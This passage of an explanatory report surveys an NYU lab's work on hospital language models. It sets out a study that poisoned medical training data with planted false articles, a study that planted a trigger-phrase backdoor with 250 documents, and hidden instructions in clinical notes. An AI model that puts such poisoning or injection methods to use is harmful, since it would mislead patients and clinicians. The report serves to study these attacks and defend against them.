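| Model | Size | Fine-tuned on the tasks? | Average AUC | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
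| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes, partly | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

Without fine-tuning, even the best general model did poorly on every task except predicting death, where DeepSeek R1 came within two points of the fine-tuned Lang1. The team guesses that this is because published case reports describe the signs of approaching death well, while little on the internet helps predict whether an insurer will refuse a claim. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 was no better than chance at the five tasks, however long it was pretrained on millions of notes. It needed examples labeled with the outcome, such as whether a patient returned to the hospital.

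The 2026 revision changed some of the figures but not the conclusion. In the 2025 abstract, models without fine-tuning scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on the four harder tasks, and Lang1-1B led fine-tuned general models by 3.64 to 6.75 points. In the 2026 version, the best model without fine-tuning scored 60.4% to 71.1% on those tasks, and Lang1-1B led the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model by an average of 4.7 points.

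That 4.7-point lead is the fairest measure of what Lang1's specialised pretraining achieved, because both models were trained on labelled NYU examples. However, the team retrained all of Lang1's parameters but, to save memory, trained only a small set of added parameters in the larger model. The 25.7-point lead over GPT-4o is a much weaker measure, because GPT-4o had no labelled examples. The team also could not read GPT-4o's probabilities directly, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. This method gives only eleven possible scores, which leaves many patients tied and may have lowered GPT-4o's AUC.

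Lang1's average AUC was only slightly higher than NYUTron's, despite the far larger training set, and the 7-billion-parameter version added little more. The clearer improvement was in flexibility. Training a single Lang1-1B on all five tasks, instead of a separate model for each, lowered its average score by only 0.4 points, compared with 10.4 for Llama 3.2. Lang1 also transferred better to another hospital. In predicting readmissions at the Boston hospital, the version fine-tuned on NYU patients scored only 1.2 points below the one fine-tuned on Boston's own patients.

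### Small hospital models or large general ones?

Oermann has favoured smaller models since NYUTron, telling Healthcare IT News (*NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*) that the team used medium-sized models and highly refined data for healthcare tasks. The Lang1 paper adds an economic argument. Training the 1-billion-parameter model took about 30 days on 64 chips and would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices. Patients' notes also never have to leave the hospital. Few hospitals have 180 million notes to train on, though, so adapting an existing open model, which is cheaper, looks more realistic for most of them.

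Some outside evidence supports this case. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with about 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), fine-tuned on a hospital's own data, that sorted patients' requests better than two far larger models, one general and one medical. As with GPT-4o on ReMedE, the larger models had not been trained on the hospital's data, which the study acknowledges. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Google's MedGemma team found that its small medical models beat much larger general ones on some image tasks. Larger models often did better overall, but the most expensive one cost 500 times as much to run as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma.

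Other results favour general models. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), general models tended to outperform medical ones, especially at answering questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt, a set of prompting techniques with which a general model matched or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard benchmarks. But the same review cites BRIDGE, a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks from real clinical data, in which even the strongest commercial models were unreliable.

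The most contested evidence for general models comes from Oermann's laboratory. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, compared general models with commercial AI assistants for doctors. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 500 benchmark questions. A panel of three AI models marked the answers. A reviewer of the first version, in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), found "fundamental flaws" in the design but accepted that the main observation might be "directionally correct". Reviewers also objected that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three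 physicians from a group of twelve judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did better.

Both companies criticised the paper. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study because the team had published only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence came out ahead in a later preprint, but the company had helped to run that study and paid the physicians who marked the answers. The blind judgements by physicians are the strongest part of the NYU study, and two outside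 experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, thought so too. Ghassemi added that the general models' fluent style probably helped them.

The laboratory's two findings are compatible. Published text usually contains the answer to a doctor's question about a drug or a diagnosis, and the largest general models have learned a great deal of that text. But the best guide to whether a particular patient will be back at NYU Langone within a month is what happened to similar patients there. The specialised systems in the two studies also differ, since OpenEvidence and UpToDate build on medical literature and Lang1 on one hospital's records.

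It is less certain that Lang1 would still win today. The general models in the 2026 version of the ReMedE results were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and several Llama models, none released after January 2025. The *Nature Medicine* study included newer models but tested them on medical questions, not on ReMedE. NYU Langone cannot publish the patient records behind the benchmark, so outsiders cannot run newer models on it themselves. Jiang and colleagues plan to offer ReMedE as a secure service where trusted researchers could submit models for scoring without seeing the notes.

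## What has Oermann's group found about the dangers of medical language models, and what do they conclude?

The general models that did well on doctors' questions learned much of their medicine from the open internet, where anyone can publish false claims. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tried to find out how little false text it would take to make such a model more harmful. Oermann was the last of the paper's 33 authors.

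### The data-poisoning study

The team simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open collection of training text. Some of its sources, such as raw web pages, have no checks, while others, such as PubMed (the US National Library of Medicine's collection of biomedical papers), have strict ones. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, but web pages contribute a significant part.

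The team chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to them, TechSpot reported. In each field, the team wrote false articles about ten topics and apparently kept the other ten as controls, to see whether the damage would spread to them.

The researchers trained their own models from scratch, although NYU Langone's article for physicians wrongly implies that they poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They began with seven models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 31 billion tokens. One model was trained without any added false text. For each of the three fields, they trained one model with 0.5% of its training tokens replaced by false text and another with 1%. The token counts in the supplement show that these percentages are shares of all the training text, although TechSpot describes them as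 shares of the text on the chosen topics.

Each model then completed short prompts, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks". The team read hundreds of the resulting passages, from clean and poisoned models, and judged which were harmful. The poisoned models wrote harmful passages more often about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical topics too.

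The best-known result comes from another experiment, on vaccines. According to the paper, as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot gives a different figure for the same amount of false data, reporting that "over 7 percent" of answers contained incorrect information.

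The 4.8% is an increase over a clean model, while TechSpot's 7% appears to be the total share of bad answers. The two figures may also come from different models. Training on 100 billion tokens matches the study's larger model, which had 4 billion parameters, and the 7% could belong to a smaller one. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore would not reliably give the clean model's error rate.

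The 4.8% rise is almost certainly in percentage points. If a clean model wrote harmful text 10% of the time, a relative rise of 4.8% would bring it to 10.5%, a difference too small to detect by reading a few hundred passages.

Even in percentage points, the evidence at this dose is modest. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, not far below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the team had tried several doses. Six of the ten vaccine openings also steered the model towards safety or harm, with words such as "dangers" and "side effects". The clean model got the same openings, so the comparison is fair, but the total share of harmful answers is a poor guide to how the model would answer ordinary questions. Tangermann's headline, that "the whole thing becomes compromised", greatly overstates the finding.

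### Why the benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and two medical parts of the general test MMLU. This may be the study's most useful finding, because developers often cite such scores as evidence that a model is fit for medicine.

The benchmarks cover much more of medicine than each attack targeted. MedMCQA alone spans more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so few of its questions would cover the ten topics in the false articles. PubMedQA supplies the research abstract behind each question, so a model can answer from the abstract even if it has learned something false. The reviewers found the harm in paragraphs of advice, but a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rate the right option above the others.

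Another, more mundane explanation is that models this small probably score little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores would have little room to fall. A large model that normally scores 90% might show the damage more clearly.

### The proposed defence

The team first tried to repair poisoned models with standard methods. They told a model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harm, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful text. But unlike commercial chatbots, these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the team acknowledged that the results might differ for models that had.

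Their own defence checks the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relations, without changing the model itself. It works in four steps.

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and breaks it into claims with three parts: a medical term, a relation and a second term. "Aspirin", "does not treat" and "hemorrhagic stroke" make one claim.
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches finds the closest terms and relation in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
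3. The program looks for the matched claim in the graph, which holds 416,302 relations between 21,706 medical concepts. If the claim is missing, the program treats it as false.
4. For a negative claim, the program reverses the verdict. The graph has no entry for aspirin treating hemorrhagic stroke, so the claim that it does not passes.

The program flags whatever fails. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%.

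The method would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. Together with the accuracy of 78.1% given in the supplement, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the program flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, then out of 1,000 answers the program would catch 46 of the 50 harmful ones but also flag about 536 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be right. The false alarm rate was lower, about 22%, in a separate test in which people seem to have extracted the claims by hand, so much of the problem may lie in the program's first step, extracting the claims.

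The program would miss some errors. A wrong dose or a missing warning does not fit easily into two terms and a relation, and a general database cannot show that a treatment is wrong for a particular patient. The graph's builders extracted it automatically from PubMed, so it may contain outdated claims. It will also lack new treatments, so the program would flag claims about them as false.

NYU Langone's article describes the method as easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. That may be true of the database search, but the version the team tested relied on GPT-4 for the first step. Oermann said in the article that the framework "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs", but it looks more like a promising first filter.

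### Would the attack work on current commercial models?

Commercial models are far larger than the ones in the study, and it is unclear whether size protects them. Alber and colleagues assumed that an attack's effect depends on the share of false text in the training data. They therefore estimated that an attack on LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles instead of 2,000.

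Later work on a different attack suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that made a model produce gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. If medical falsehoods behaved the same way, 2,000 articles might do as much damage to a very large model as to a small one.

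Models probably don't learn false medical claims in the same way as trigger phrases. A trigger phrase is new to the model, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it, whereas a false claim about vaccines is contradicted by all the accurate text about vaccines that the model reads. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) supports this distinction. In two families of models, the tendency to repeat debunked medical claims tracked the proportion of supporting documents more closely than their number. This is only a correlation in a few models, but it suggests that the proportion still matters for false beliefs, and that models are more vulnerable on subjects with little written about them.

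The NYU team also put its false articles directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past any filters a company applies to web pages, and the team did not test this step. Carew also considers the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

Later training, including the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, also affects these risks. *Diagnosing our datasets* asked instruction-trained models directly about the evidence for false medical claims, and 85% of the responses denied the claims while 10% supported them. The answers could change with the wording of the question. All the models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but two of them accepted the premise when asked how vaccines contain microchips. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But fine-tuning can also introduce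 harmful behavior, and Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) found both open and proprietary models vulnerable to malicious manipulation in medical tasks.

The NYU study is good evidence that a small amount of false text can harm a small, raw model, but weak evidence about the products doctors and patients now use. Its 0.001% figure should not be applied to those products.

A more immediate danger may be false text that reaches a model while it is in use. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues this about systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, since a web page or clinical note can carry hidden instructions. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media posts.

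In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a panel of clinicians, students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 answers that strong models had given after reading planted misinformation. The panel put 34 (38%) in the worst category, wrong answers that relied on the false text and could cause serious harm. Because every case included misinformation, 38% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

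### Exam scores and irrelevant details

Two more of the laboratory's 2025 studies found that medical exam scores can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions without the options and gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The models' scores fell by an average of 39.4 percentage points without the options. People's scores fell by 22.3 points, so more than half of the models' drop could reflect the harder format. The remaining 17 points are the better measure of how much multiple-choice tests overstate the models' ability.

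The team then hid more and more of each question. With only the options visible, the models still beat guessing by an average of 6.7 points, and GPT-4o chose the right answer 37% of the time. The models may have used patterns in how examiners write correct options, or remembered some of the questions from training. *Scientific Reports* published the study that November as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

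*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) kept the multiple-choice format and added an irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. The sentence used a medical term from one of the wrong answers, either in a non-medical sense or about someone other than the patient. One question asks what kind of virus caused a boy's urinary infection. In the added sentence, the boy jokes that a mystery novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, and its response called the joke a "direct clue" while noting that such a virus does not typically cause urinary infections.

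The table gives the average loss of accuracy for each kind of model.

| Models | Medical word in a non-medical sense | Medical detail about someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Open, general | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Open, medically fine-tuned | 10.0% | 9.0% |

The largest loss for any model was 17.9%. Models that did better on the original questions were usually less affected by distractions, and the reasoning models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were affected least. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the losses are probably smaller now. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. Medical fine-tuning didn't help overall either, although one fine-tuned model, Meerkat, was clearly more robust than its base model.

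The team also tested retrieval, which developers often recommend for making medical models more accurate. In retrieval, a program finds relevant text and adds it to the question. Most models did worse when the added text came from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3% to a gain of 1.9%.

Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that language models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant details. The study doesn't fully establish this, because it didn't give the altered questions to doctors. A student who has learned that every detail in an exam question is there for a reason might also take the DNA remark as a hint. Still, real medical notes are full of copied and irrelevant text, and software that drafts notes from recorded conversations may add more. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models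 on the self-assessment* (2025), from the same group, found that distracting text lowered the accuracy of every model tested on neurosurgical exam questions. *EXCISE* (2026), by other researchers, presents a method for finding and removing distracting sentences.

The laboratory does not seem to have followed these studies with a paper in 2026 that deals mainly with safety or privacy.

### Oermann's stated views

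In public comments on the poisoning study, Oermann has focused mostly on where training data come from, telling NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data", which exposes them to poor and sometimes inaccurate information. Oermann hopes the models will become "trusted clinical adjuncts" that help physicians with diagnosis and treatment, but thinks they need better safeguards first. In a passage that Tangermann quotes, the paper more firmly advises against any use of language models for "diagnostic or therapeutic tasks" until those safeguards exist.

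NYUTron and Lang1 predict outcomes and don't give medical advice, so using them in a hospital would be compatible with this. Oermann does not seem to have added to the NYUTron paper's brief warning about doctors relying too much on AI.

Oermann, whose early training included bioethics, co-wrote two commentaries on chatbots that NYU OLAB lists under 2023. He wrote the two-page "On chatbots and generative artificial intelligence" with Kondziolka for *Neurosurgery*, and the three-page "ChatGPT and the Law of the Horse" with Cheung and Nasir-Moin for *The American Journal of Bioethics*. The second title borrows a phrase from a 1990s legal debate about whether the internet needed its own body of law. Sceptics argued that general rules were enough, just as courts settle disputes over horses without a special law of horses.

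Oermann does not seem to have taken a public position on government regulation of AI or on the risk that much more advanced systems might escape human control. The poisoning paper mentions "current calls for improved data provenance and transparent LLM development", but its stated aim is to raise awareness.

In the distraction paper, Oermann, who is the last author, and his colleagues argue that today's language models do not reason as doctors do. This is consistent with his view that AI and human intelligence pose "fundamentally the same question."
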